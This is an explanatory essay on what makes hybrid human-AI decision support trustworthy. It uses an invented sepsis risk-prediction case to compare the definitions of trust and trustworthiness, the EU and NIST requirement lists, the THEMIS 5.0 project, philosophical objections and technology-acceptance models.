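# Trustworthiness of hybrid human-AI decision support: the concept and its components

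## Hybrid decision support and the basic terms

In hybrid decision support, an artificial intelligence (AI) system and one or more people each contribute to a decision. For example, a doctor may use a computer's risk estimate to choose a treatment, a judge may read a software recommendation before passing sentence, or a moderator may check the posts that a classifier has flagged on a social network. The term *hybrid decision support system* covers the people as well as the software. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the computer-science literature, defines such a system by its task, its human and machine agents, the steps each of them performs and their joint behaviour. Whether a hybrid system deserves trust therefore depends on the people and how they work with the software, as well as on the software itself.

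Hybrid decision support lies between full automation and unaided human work. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019), a study of which tasks people would delegate to AI, offered respondents four levels of assistance. At the first level, the AI does everything once someone has assigned the task. At the second, the AI performs the task but asks for suggestions or confirmation. At the third, the person does most of the work and the AI offers help. At the fourth, there is no AI. Hybrid decision support covers the second and third levels.

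The border with ordinary tools is less sharp. A thermometer also gives a doctor a number that bears on a decision, but a doctor using a thermometer is not usually called a hybrid system. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work builds on, define automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes", and contrast it with simple tools whose behaviour people easily understand. A thermometer reports one quantity from which the doctor must draw an inference, whereas a risk model weighs the evidence and gives a partial answer to the doctor's question. Some cases fall in between, such as a printed chart on which a nurse adds up points, where the weighing is built in but every step is visible.

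Organisations have tended not to fully automate high-stakes decisions. *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (2024) cites medical diagnoses and court decisions as areas where AI aids people without replacing them. The usual reasons, according to *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), are that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable for a decision, and that the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes applications. Medicine dominates the research. In the literature review *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), the most common role for AI was assisting a human decision-maker. Sixteen systems had this role, and healthcare staff were the users of 15 of them. Healthcare is also one of three test sectors, along with logistics and media, in THEMIS 5.0, a European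 project on trustworthy hybrid systems that includes the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF.

### A clinician, a risk prediction and a patient

An invented but ordinary case serves as the example throughout. A woman is in hospital with an infection. Software analyses her record and displays an estimated 35 per cent probability that she will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within a day. The clinician on duty examines her, thinks she looks well, and has to decide whether to start strong antibiotics now or keep monitoring her. The antibiotics have side effects, but if she is developing sepsis, delaying them could kill her.

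The clinician is the *operator*, the person who works with the AI output and makes or approves the decision. The patient is the *decision subject*. She has the most at stake, but usually takes no part in weighing the prediction and may never learn that the AI made one.

### Ways of dividing the work

In the most common arrangement, the AI advises. The clinician sees the 35 per cent and then decides. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) distinguishes an AI-first workflow, in which the recommendation comes before any human judgement, from a human-first one, in which the person commits to a provisional decision before seeing it. In earlier experiments, people were faster and more confident with the AI-first workflow, but less likely to follow wrong recommendations with the human-first one. Designers can also vary what the clinician sees. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) concerns disclosure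 policies, under which the human always decides and the software controls only what appears on the screen. One earlier method it describes estimates, case by case, whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. If the person is, the system withholds the recommendation or shows it only after she has made her own judgement.

In a second arrangement, the human reviews what the AI has done. For example, the software might order antibiotics for every patient above a threshold, and the clinician can cancel the order. Punzi and colleagues write this kind of oversight as a function that takes the case, the machine's prediction, the human's own expertise and, in its fullest version, the machine itself, and returns "accept" or "reject". They add that overseers often have no access to the machine itself, or do not consider it. The reviewer may also not see every case. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI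 Collaboration* (2026), a typical rule calls in the human only when the AI's confidence score is low, so the human does not see errors the AI makes with high confidence. A person can accept or reject an output under both review and advice, but if a busy clinician does nothing, the patient gets the antibiotics under review and does not get them under advice.

Designers can instead split the cases. In *learning to defer*, the best-known version, an algorithm decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) gives the example of hospital appointments, where an algorithm uses a classifier's confidence scores to assign most patients to time slots and leaves the rest to a human who has more accurate information about how likely each patient is to attend a given slot. On the ward, the software might take low-risk patients off close monitoring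 by itself and pass the doubtful cases to the clinician. Each patient then gets either an automated decision or a human one, so the system is hybrid only across the ward as a whole. A patient who trusts "the doctor working with the computer" may therefore be trusting a collaboration that did not take place in her case.

In the last arrangement, which Berger and colleagues call a hybrid confirmation tree, a human and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer, and a second human decides if they disagree. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with AI advice on ten existing datasets that held more than 41,000 human decisions, some of them diagnoses of skin lesions and colonoscopy findings. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and needed the second human in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. The researchers calculated these results by pairing judgements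 that people had already made, and did not run the tree in a working clinic.

Real systems can mix these forms. *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* also describes *skeptical learning*, which reverses the roles in AI advice. The person decides, and the machine queries the decision when its own model gives a different answer.

### Who trusts, and whom

In research on trust, the *trustor* is the party that trusts and the *trustee* is the party that is trusted. In *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, a summary of three research workshops, Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) allow a human, an AI agent or a team to be either, and an institution can also be a trustee. The ward has at least four possible trustees: the AI, the clinician, the pair they form, and the hospital that bought the software and wrote the rules for its use.

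Three people may have to decide whether to trust, and each faces a different choice. The clinician decides whether to act on the software's prediction. Her supervisor decides whether to let her keep working with the software without being checked, which requires judging how she and the software perform together over many patients, including whether she overrides predictions at the right times. The patient has to judge mostly by the clinician and the hospital. A patient who has never met the clinician may trust her because of the education and regulation behind her role, as Lee and See describe people trusting engineers.

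One of these attitudes is poor evidence for another. Lee and See report research in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on how just and supportive they found it. With AI, the attitudes are also hard to tell apart. Tielman and colleagues consider it an open problem whether anyone can separate trust in an AI system from trust in the people behind it, such as the company that built it or the manager who introduced it. A clinician who tells a researcher that she trusts the software may partly be expressing trust in the head of department who introduced it.

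Most studies have examined the trustworthiness of the AI alone, but *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) examined that of the whole decision process. Its 320 online participants each rated two written scenarios, one about a meal plan and one about a prison sentence. On a four-point scale, processes in which a human decided with AI help scored 2.3 for trustworthiness and processes in which the AI decided alone scored 2.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Information about how developers had trained and tested the model had a larger effect, raising the average from 2.0 to 2.4. One participant, imagining being sentenced this way, distrusted any system with input into important decisions, even though the judge had the final say. The study measured how trustworthy the processes seemed to crowd workers reading a few sentences of text, and did not test whether the processes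 were trustworthy.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor, and it does not depend on whether the trustor can monitor or control them. Trust in this sense requires the trustor to have something to lose. It also requires more than predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict his reaction but will not be willing to risk telling him.

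Mayer and colleagues had employees and managers in mind, and they restrict their definition of trust to trustees whom the trustor sees as acting with volition, which fits software badly. Lee and See drop this restriction and define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the agent shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the trustee's output, which researchers can measure, for example as the share of recommendations that a clinician follows. A clinician may trust the software and still not use it because she has no time to open the program.

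*Trustworthiness* is a property of the trustee, but its definition varies. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, list two definitions: a property that leads people to trust a system, and a property that justifies their trust. Only the second allows for misplaced trust, since under the first a persuasive but useless risk score would count as trustworthy. Here, trustworthiness therefore means the properties that would justify trusting a party for a given task, and *perceived trustworthiness* means a trustor's estimate of those properties, right or wrong.

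Mayer and colleagues divide these properties into ability, benevolence and integrity, each of which is a matter of degree. The three can vary independently. For example, a well-meaning mentor who does not know the organisation can still seriously damage a protégé's career. Lee and See match each of the three properties to a counterpart in automation.

| Facet of a person, after Mayer and colleagues | Counterpart in automation, after Lee and See | On the ward |
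|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill within a specific domain | Performance: what the automation does, and how reliably | Does the clinician recognise early sepsis? Does the software catch most patients who go on to develop it? |
| Integrity: keeping to principles that the trustor accepts | Process: whether the algorithms suit the situation | Does the clinician own up to mistakes? Does the software respond to signs of infection, or to quirks of record-keeping? |
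| Benevolence: wanting to do the trustor good, profit aside | Purpose: why people built the automation, and whether its use fits that intent | Does the clinician put the patient before the shortage of beds? Did the developers aim to catch sepsis or to cut the drugs bill? |

The match is loosest in the lower rows. Ashoori and Weisz report the criticism that nobody has spelled out what it would mean for a machine to act with integrity, and the benevolence in the last row is that of the developers and the hospital. Benevolence also depends on who is doing the trusting. Tielman and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness is more than an objective property of the trustee, because a trustee may share one trustor's values and not another's. For example, software that limits antibiotic use might serve the hospital well but a particular patient badly.

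*Calibration* is the match between trust and actual trustworthiness. Lee and See call the mismatches overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust, where it falls short. A good match on average may not be enough. If the software works well for most patients but poorly for those with transplants, a clinician who trusts it equally for both groups will trust it too much for the transplant patients. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks specificity. Peters and Visser think a definition built on willingness to be vulnerable gives little help against overtrust, because a clinician who overtrusts a system needs to be able to spot reasons not to rely on it. They propose a healthy measure of distrust alongside trust.

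Trust can exist without trustworthiness. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Reliance can also exist without trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that controls, or a lack of alternatives, can make people cooperate with someone they do not trust. Suppose the hospital requires antibiotics above 30 per cent and a written justification for every exception. The clinician has a low opinion of the software, but it is three in the morning and she has eleven other patients, so she follows the number. Someone counting her decisions would see only that she complied.

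These definitions fit a single trustee fairly well but are harder to apply to a human-AI pair. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. When it was right and contradicted a person's own judgement, the person adopted its advice in only 34 per cent of cases. That 34 per cent is an average over tasks as different as reading beer reviews and spotting lesions, so it does not predict what would happen on a hospital ward. It does show that people can disregard much of an AI's correct advice when they make decisions. This leaves open whether a competent clinician and an AI that meets every technical requirement form a trustworthy pair.

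## How trustworthiness is defined, and of what

Whether a competent clinician and well-built software form a trustworthy pair depends partly on how "trustworthy" is defined. Some definitions rest on what observers perceive, and others on whether the trustee keeps to a stated contract. Governments and standards bodies have mostly listed requirements, and the European project THEMIS 5.0 also includes the effects of decisions on the organisation and its people. The definitions also differ on who or what is called trustworthy and who judges whether it is. Most were written for software rather than for a person and software working together.

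### Perceived qualities

Trustworthiness can be defined by how people perceive something. Kioskli, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Human-Centric AI Trustworthiness Risk Management Framework*, write that an artefact counts as trustworthy if people perceive it as capable, honest and kind. These qualities are close to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer and colleagues look for in a person. Under this definition, trustworthiness is a property of the artefact, but each user judges whether the artefact has it, so the same sepsis software could be trustworthy to the day shift and untrustworthy to the night shift. Kioskli and colleagues expect such differences because they think users' perceptions depend on their personalities and beliefs as well as on the artefact's output.

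Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues report in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness* that researchers first applied Mayer's three qualities, which include benevolence, directly to technology, then disagreed over whether this made sense for things without will or moral agency. One group replaced them with functionality, reliability and helpfulness. Lee and See's alternative is performance, process and purpose, but these terms can refer either to facts about the automation or to a user's beliefs about it. A definition based only on perceived qualities cannot account for misplaced trust, because it includes no facts to check the user's beliefs against.

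Bisconti and colleagues try to connect what observers believe about a system with the facts about it. An observer compares what the system does with a mental model of how it should behave to reach a goal. If the gap is small, the observer infers that the system has the inner characteristics it needs and calls it trustworthy. A large gap makes the observer uncertain, as when someone watches a robot pour water jerkily and doubts that the glass will end up full. Bisconti and colleagues add that the system must really have the characteristics its behaviour suggests.

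Judging trustworthiness by comparison with a mental model could work against useful software. A clinician expects sepsis to come with fever and a fast pulse, so an estimate that rises when those signs appear fits her model. If the estimate rises because of a pattern in the blood results that she would not have noticed, she may consider the software less trustworthy because it doesn't fit her model, even though these are the cases where it could help her most.

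Bisconti and colleagues also suggest that human oversight makes a system seem more trustworthy, because observers find a person easier to predict than a machine and extend that predictability to the machine. They offer this as theory and did not run an experiment of their own. If they are right, a patient may feel reassured that a doctor checks the computer's estimates even if the doctor approves them all unread, and the pair would seem more trustworthy without treating sepsis any better.

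### Keeping to a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trustworthiness relative to a contract, meaning a behaviour that a user expects of an AI model, whether or not anyone has written it down. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping to it. People have to choose the contract, but trustworthiness under it is a property of the model, settled by evidence about the model's behaviour and not by what users think.

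No such contract exists for the invented sepsis software, but one might contain these terms:

- The software covers adults on the general wards who have an infection and have not had a transplant.
- The estimates match what happens. Of 100 patients with estimates near 35 per cent, for instance, between 30 and 40 develop sepsis within a day.
- Of every 100 patients who develop sepsis, at least 80 had an estimate above 30 per cent at least six hours beforehand.
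- If recent blood results are missing, the screen shows a warning instead of an estimate.

The second and third terms are both necessary. Suppose that 8 in 100 patients on the ward develop sepsis. Software that displayed 8 per cent for everybody would satisfy the second term, because its estimates would match the overall frequency, but it would identify none of the patients who develop sepsis. Software that displayed 90 per cent for everybody would satisfy the third term but fail the second.

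Trustworthiness defined by a contract covers only what the contract specifies. This software could be trustworthy for patients without transplants under a contract that does not cover anyone else. It could also fulfil a bad contract. If the hospital's contract required only that the software cut antibiotic spending by 20 per cent, the software could do so while patients died of untreated sepsis. Patients would not have agreed to the contract and probably would not know its terms.

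Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust by its cause. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the model's ability to keep the contract would change the trust. A clinician who trusts the software for its professional-looking screen has unwarranted trust, even if the software is excellent, because her trust would stay the same if an update made the software worse.

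The contract above covers only the software. A contract for the clinician and software together could require the clinician to examine every patient with an estimate above 30 per cent within half an hour. It could also require that at least 75 of every 100 patients who develop sepsis receive antibiotics in time, and that no more than 10 of every 100 other patients receive them needlessly. The pair could fail this contract even if the software met its own, because the clinician might ignore too many correct warnings. The pair could also meet its contract when the software failed its own, if the clinician caught enough of the software's mistakes. Evidence that the software meets its contract is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the pair to be trustworthy. The contractual definition applies well to hybrid systems, provided that somebody writes a contract for the joint decision.

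### Lists of requirements

Public bodies have mostly treated trustworthiness as a set of requirements. *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission appointed, lists seven. The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to them as non-binding principles. Version 1.0 of the *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023 by the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for voluntary use, lists seven characteristics that partly overlap with the European requirements.

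| EU expert group, 2019 | Closest NIST characteristic, 2023 | An example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None of the seven | The clinician can override the estimate |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | The software still works after the laboratory changes its equipment |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Only staff who need the patient's record can see it |
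| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | The clinician can see which signs raised the estimate |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | The software does not miss sepsis more often in one ethnic group |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None of the seven | Wider use does not lead to more antibiotic resistance |
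| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | The hospital can find out who approved a treatment, and why |

Both lists describe characteristics of the AI system, and mostly the organisations that build or use the system decide whether it has them. The expert group published a self-assessment checklist in 2020. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement, and warns that the characteristics can conflict. For example, a hospital that hides more of each record to protect privacy may make the system's estimates less accurate. NIST also considers trustworthiness only as strong as its weakest characteristics, so high accuracy would not make up for poor security.

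The international standards bodies ISO and IEC instead use a single definition. Trustworthiness is the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable manner, as Bisconti and colleagues quote it from a 2020 technical report. Their 2022 AI terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, keeps essentially the same definition. ISO and IEC allow the term to apply to services, data and organisations as well as products, so a hospital could be trustworthy in this sense, and arguably so could a clinician working with software.

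The ISO definition makes stakeholders' expectations the standard, but stakeholders can expect different things. A finance department may expect a system to reduce prescriptions, while a patient expects it to help them survive. Stakeholders can also expect too little. If nurses have learned to expect false alarms all night, software that produces them meets their expectations. Requiring that others can verify the result gives some protection against wishful thinking but none against low standards. Bisconti and colleagues propose a paraphrase of the definition in which trustworthiness is an attribute and the outcome of meeting stakeholders' expectations. Their paraphrase leaves out verification, which is the main thing that separates the ISO definition from a definition by perceived qualities.

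A hospital cannot assess the pair by checking only the software against the EU or NIST list. The EU's human oversight requirement concerns whether the system and the organisation make oversight possible, and software can satisfy its part by providing a button, even if nobody presses it. Similarly, an on-screen explanation can meet the transparency requirement even if the clinician has no time to read it. The expert group writes more broadly in its introduction that trustworthy AI involves the trustworthiness of all the people and processes around the system, but its seven requirements do not test whether those people make good decisions.

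*AI_TAF* (2025), a risk-assessment framework, also calls for a rigorous assessment of the human actors' own trustworthiness. But good separate ratings for a clinician and the software would still be little evidence of how they work together, because an excellent diagnostician might never look at the software's output.

### The socio-technical definition in THEMIS 5.0

The THEMIS 5.0 project set out to define and assess trustworthiness specifically for hybrid decision support. It takes a *socio-technical* approach, meaning that it considers the software together with the people and organisation that use it. *THEMIS 5.0*, a page by the coordinating company, Maggioli, gives the project's dates as October 2023 to September 2026 and its budget as almost €8 million.

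CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes the aim as hybrid decision support that is trustworthy, accords with its users' needs and moral values, and fits the "key success indicators" of the setting in which it operates. This wording lists values and success indicators separately from trustworthiness, but other descriptions treat them as part of it. Kioskli and colleagues write that a trustworthy AI system must align with its users' legal, moral and ethical principles, taking account of the organisation's responsibility and its business objectives. The project's progress report to March 2025, CORDIS's *Human-centered Trustworthiness Optimisation in Hybrid Decision Support*, also includes the real effects of AI decisions on organisational goals and on people in evaluating trustworthiness.

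A definition of trustworthiness that includes the effects of decisions can distinguish between cases that a list of software characteristics would rate the same. For example, two hospitals could install identical sepsis software that passes every technical test. One has enough nurses to respond to each warning, but in the other, the warnings draw nurses away from patients who need them more, and deaths from other causes rise.

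The definition is harder to apply because users' values differ. An intensive-care doctor may accept many unnecessary prescriptions to avoid one missed case, whereas a specialist in antibiotic resistance may not. According to the progress report, the project draws on virtue ethics, duty-based ethics and utilitarianism so that systems can reflect their users' moral preferences. These users are clinicians, but their patients bear the consequences. Software that adapts to a clinician's preferences could therefore become more trustworthy by this definition while moving further from what the patient wants.

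The people who set the priorities therefore affect the result. For *Trustworthiness Optimisation Process*, a paper from the project, Fikardos, Lepenioti and colleagues (2025) consulted 22 experts and then worked with four representatives of a port, a media institution and a hospital. All three institutions cared about fairness. The hospital also cared about robustness and accuracy, the media institution about accuracy, and the port about explainability. Ruston McAleer and Borotis, in an article on the same project, report that port operators emphasised robustness, meaning that a model stays stable under changing conditions. The two accounts are compatible, since different people may have answered and people can want several things, but they suggest that a handful of representatives may not be enough to establish what a port or a hospital expects of trustworthy AI. The project consulted more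 widely in its workshops, although the progress report gives the number of participants as over 270 in one place and 188 in another.

Even users with clear values may be unable to turn them into requirements. *Towards a human-centric AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework*, a page by ATC, one of the project's partners, reports that non-technical users often struggle to understand the trade-offs in a model and so cannot confidently say which improvements they need. A clinician may want to miss fewer cases but not know how much accuracy she would give up for more robustness.

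### Who or what is trustworthy in THEMIS 5.0

Publications connected with the project disagree on whether trustworthiness depends on the observer. Kioskli and colleagues use the definition by perceived qualities in the part of their framework on human behaviour and values. CORDIS lists a later paper by two of them, Kioskli and Ramfos, among the project's publications. In *Ethics and Trust from a Human-Centric Perspective*, a talk presenting the project's approach, Asbjørn Følstad of SINTEF (2024) instead calls trustworthiness a characteristic of the AI system and places trust "in the eye of the beholder". He holds that people benefit from AI only if their trust matches how trustworthy it actually is, and links to a news report about sanctions on a lawyer over the use of ChatGPT. In such a case the user perceives the system too favourably, so that perception cannot be what makes the system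 trustworthy.

Kioskli and colleagues' paper contains both sides of this disagreement. Besides the perceived qualities, it describes trustworthiness as the reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and accountability of AI systems, which a system could have without anyone noticing. One way to reconcile the two is to treat "capable, honest and kind" as a description of *perceived* trustworthiness. Their framework would then measure both perceptions of the system and its actual properties, and a difference between the results would be useful information about calibration.

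Neither definition is adequate for a pair made up of a clinician and software. A patient who judges by perceived qualities mostly sees the clinician. She can tell whether the clinician listens and explains, but not how often the clinician rejects the software's correct warnings. A kind clinician who has used the software poorly would therefore seem trustworthy, and so would the pair.

Følstad's definition corrects for false impressions but leaves out the clinician's part in the result. Suppose the software gives a correct warning for 80 of every 100 patients who develop sepsis. One clinician acts on 70 of those warnings and another on 30. The software is equally trustworthy in both cases, so its characteristics do not explain why the first clinician gives timely treatment to 40 more patients in every 100. In Følstad's terms, the second clinician may trust the software too little. For the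 patient, however, the trustee is the clinician and the software together, so such poorly calibrated trust makes the pair less trustworthy.

The rest of Følstad's talk covers more than his definition does. His diagram of the project's method shows an AI system and an operator in a socio-technical environment, and includes the impact of decisions among the things to assess. That impact depends on what the operator does, so it cannot be a characteristic of the software alone.

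Fikardos and colleagues put people into the formal definition. In their model, an AI system consists of four sets:

AIS = ⟨S, A, H, R⟩

S contains the stages of the system's life, from planning to operation, and A contains the system's assets, such as datasets and models. H contains the human actors, and R contains the risks. The trustworthiness assessment uses a risk-management method to combine technical measurements of the system with the risks. Since H can include users, a clinician could be part of the system whose trustworthiness the hospital assesses.

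In practice, her role in this model is mainly to supply information and preferences. Fikardos and colleagues give examples of measurements that concern the software, such as whether a model's predictions discriminate between groups. A hospital could complete the assessment without finding out whether she can recognise a wrong estimate. To assess her and the software together, it would also have to measure what she decides with and without the software.

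What is being assessed may also change from one decision to the next. SINTEF describes its role in the project as developing tools to balance human and AI involvement according to each situation's demands and risks. Evidence about joint decisions does not apply to decisions the software makes alone.

A more recent description from people involved in the project is broader but still applies trustworthiness to the AI system. Følstad and other project members helped organise a workshop in August 2026, with the project's support. The *Preface to the Proceedings of TRUST-AI 2026* (2026) describes trustworthiness over the lifetime of an AI system as covering technical attributes, effects on business and society, and ethical and legal requirements. This resolves the conflict over perceived qualities by basing trustworthiness on properties that do not depend on the observer, but the operator's judgement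 is not one of them.

### Trustworthiness or mere reliability

All of these definitions allow software to be trustworthy, which several philosophers deny. Their objection starts from a distinction between trusting and relying that Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She describes Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. They relied on him without trusting him. For Baier, to trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to their possible ill will, or lack of goodwill, while not expecting it. Software has neither goodwill nor ill will, so if the sepsis estimate is wrong, the software has failed without betraying anyone.

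Karen Jones makes a similar demand of the trustee. In *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), she argues that only things with wills can be trusted, although she counts firms and government bodies among them. Her more exact condition in *Trustworthiness* (2012) is that a person is trustworthy towards someone in a given area if she is competent in it and would treat the fact that the other is counting on her as a compelling reason to act as expected. A clinician can meet this condition, for example by going back to check on the woman with the infection because she knows the woman depends on her. The software does not meet it, because it would calculate the same 35 per cent whether a patient's life depended on the result or an engineer was testing it with old records.

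Mark Ryan applied the objection to AI in *In AI We Trust: Ethics, Artificial Intelligence, and Reliability* (2020). He considers three accounts of trust. On a rational account, the trustor predicts what the trustee will do, for example from past performance. An affective account adds goodwill, and a normative account adds that the trustee can be held responsible. Ryan accepts that AI can satisfy the rational account, but regards this as reliance rather than trust. He argues that AI fails the other two because it has no feelings towards anyone and cannot be held responsible for what it does. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy, as the EU expert group and others do, will draw attention away from the responsibility of those who develop and use it.

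One reply is that engineers and philosophers are using the same word for different things. Lee and See dropped the requirement of volition because they wanted to explain why people use automation too much or too little, and they could do so without the concept of goodwill. Similarly, a philosopher could replace "trustworthy" in Jacovi and colleagues' definition with "reliable under contract" without changing its substance. The reply works as a defence of the research, but it does not remove Ryan's worry, since a patient who reads that her hospital uses "trustworthy AI" is likely to understand the word in its ordinary sense.

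C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) that the ordinary sense of trust already extends to objects. He thinks people trust something when they rely on it and have stopped questioning whether it will hold. A climber can trust a rope in this way, and may feel something like betrayal if it breaks. The clinician at three in the morning may trust the risk model in the same way, having long ago stopped asking whether the estimates are right. This only partly answers Baier and Jones. Nguyen shows that people can have an attitude towards objects that goes beyond ordinary reliance, but it does not follow that a rope or a risk model can owe the climber or the patient anything.

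Another reply is that the people who made the software supply the missing motives. In *Intentional Machines*, Starke, van den Brule and colleagues (2022) defend trust in medical AI by arguing that such systems carry their makers' intentions. If developers set the threshold low because they feared missing a case, their concern for patients affects every warning. This accounts for Lee and See's "purpose", and for a patient's anger on learning that a company tuned its software to sell more drugs. However, the motives still belong to the developers, so they give the patient a reason to trust or distrust the company. Jones would allow this, so the reply concedes much of the objection about the software itself.

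A hybrid system seems to avoid the problem because, unlike software alone, it includes someone who can be trustworthy. The clinician has motives, knows that the patient is counting on her and can answer for what she does. If she approves a treatment without looking at the patient, she has let the patient down in Baier's sense.

The clinician's goodwill does not extend to everything the system does, though. If she always follows the estimate, the software in effect chooses the treatment, and her concern for the patient makes no difference to that choice. Under learning to defer, she may have had no part in the decision. She also needs competence, which in Jones's condition now has to include knowing when to disregard the software. A caring clinician who cannot tell a good estimate from a bad one is not trustworthy for this task. To learn the difference, she may need test results that only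 the developer or the hospital has.

Joshua Hatherley argues in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020) that if patients have to rely on AI where they used to trust a clinician, the relationship of trust between patient and clinician suffers. Whether this happens would depend on how clinicians use the software. A clinician who treats the software's estimate as one more piece of evidence still makes a judgement that the patient can hold her to account for.

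Adding a person answers the objection for the pair but not for the software, which remains at best reliable. The pair's only goodwill is the clinician's. Calling the pair trustworthy in the philosophers' sense is therefore a claim about people. It means that the clinician uses the software competently and for the patient's sake, and that the hospital has given her software and working conditions that allow her to do so. The engineering definitions supply one part of the evidence for that claim, namely whether the software is reliable enough to use in her decisions.

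## Trust, acceptance and empowerment

In a hospital that uses sepsis software, trust is a clinician's attitude to the software, acceptance is her intention to use it or her actual use of it, and empowerment is an increase in what she can understand, decide and bring about. The hospital can easily ask its clinicians whether they trust the software and feel more in control of their work, and count how often they open it. But trust, acceptance and empowerment can all be high while patients get the wrong treatment. The trustworthiness of the decisions that clinicians make with the software is distinct from all three, because it depends on facts such as how reliably patients with sepsis get antibiotics in time.

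Researchers do not always distinguish trust from acceptance. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari et al., 2024), a review of 329 papers, quotes a definition of trust in AI that starts with "the willingness of people to accept AI". If trust is willingness to accept, the claim that trust leads to acceptance is true by definition and cannot be tested.

### Models of acceptance

Research on acceptance began because employees barely used the computer systems their organisations had. The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) explains use by two beliefs. *Perceived usefulness* is how far a person believes a system would improve her performance at work, and *perceived ease of use* is how far she believes using it would take little effort. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, found that ease of use correlated with current usage at 0.45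 in one study and with future usage at 0.59 in another. Usefulness correlated more strongly with usage in both. His results also suggested that ease of use increases usage partly by making a system seem more useful.

Another early test, *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), followed users for 14 weeks. By the end, perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in their intentions to use the technology, while the small effect of ease of use had faded. Intention correlated with usage at 0.63. On the ward, this would mean that clinicians put up with an awkward interface if they think the estimates help their patients.

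Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, merged TAM and seven other models into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). It has four main factors:

- *Performance expectancy* is the belief that the system will improve one's work. The clinician expects to catch sepsis earlier.
- *Effort expectancy* is the belief that the system is easy to learn and use. She can find the estimate without opening three menus.
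- *Social influence* is the pressure she perceives from people who matter to her, such as a senior doctor who asks why she ignored a warning.
- *Facilitating conditions* are the equipment, training and support that she believes are available to her.

In UTAUT, expected performance, expected effort and social influence affect the intention to use a system. Facilitating conditions affect use directly, since a clinician who wants to see the estimate can't if the ward has no free computer. TheorizeIt's *Unified theory of acceptance and use of technology*, a reference page, reports that UTAUT accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in intentions in later longitudinal tests.

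Neither model originally included trust. Researchers added it in studies of online shopping, where customers pay sellers they cannot see. Pavlou (2003), in *Consumer Acceptance of Electronic Commerce*, combined TAM with trust and risk, while Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003), in *Trust and TAM in online shopping*, combined it with trust alone. Gefen and colleagues found that customers trusted a seller more if they believed that it had nothing to gain by cheating and that its website had safety mechanisms. They also trusted a seller more if its site looked typical and was easy to use. A dishonest seller can copy a typical layout, so some of what increases trust, and therefore acceptance, has little to do with whether the seller deserves either.

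### A recent study of acceptance

*Beyond willingness* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended UTAUT with trust and perceived risk to study AI decision support in Chinese hospital pharmacies. The tasks of such systems include suggesting doses and warning about drug interactions. Between April and August 2025, the researchers sent an online questionnaire to 400 pharmacists in 19 provinces, and they analysed 338 of the replies. The questionnaire measured each factor with three questions on a five-point scale. The researchers then used structural equation modelling, which estimates the links between several factors at once.

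| Link | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| Performance expectancy to intention | 0.308 |
| Social influence to intention | 0.290 (not significant, p = 0.053) |
| Effort expectancy to intention | 0.274 |
| Trust to intention | 0.252 |
| Perceived risk to intention | −0.164 |
| Intention to use | 0.676 |
| Facilitating conditions to use | 0.326 |

The coefficient for trust means that if two pharmacists were alike in the other factors but one was a standard deviation more trusting, her intention to use the system would be about a quarter of a standard deviation stronger. Multiplying this coefficient by the one linking intention with use gives about 0.17 for the link between trust and use. Trust therefore mattered about as much as ease of use, but use also depended on many other things.

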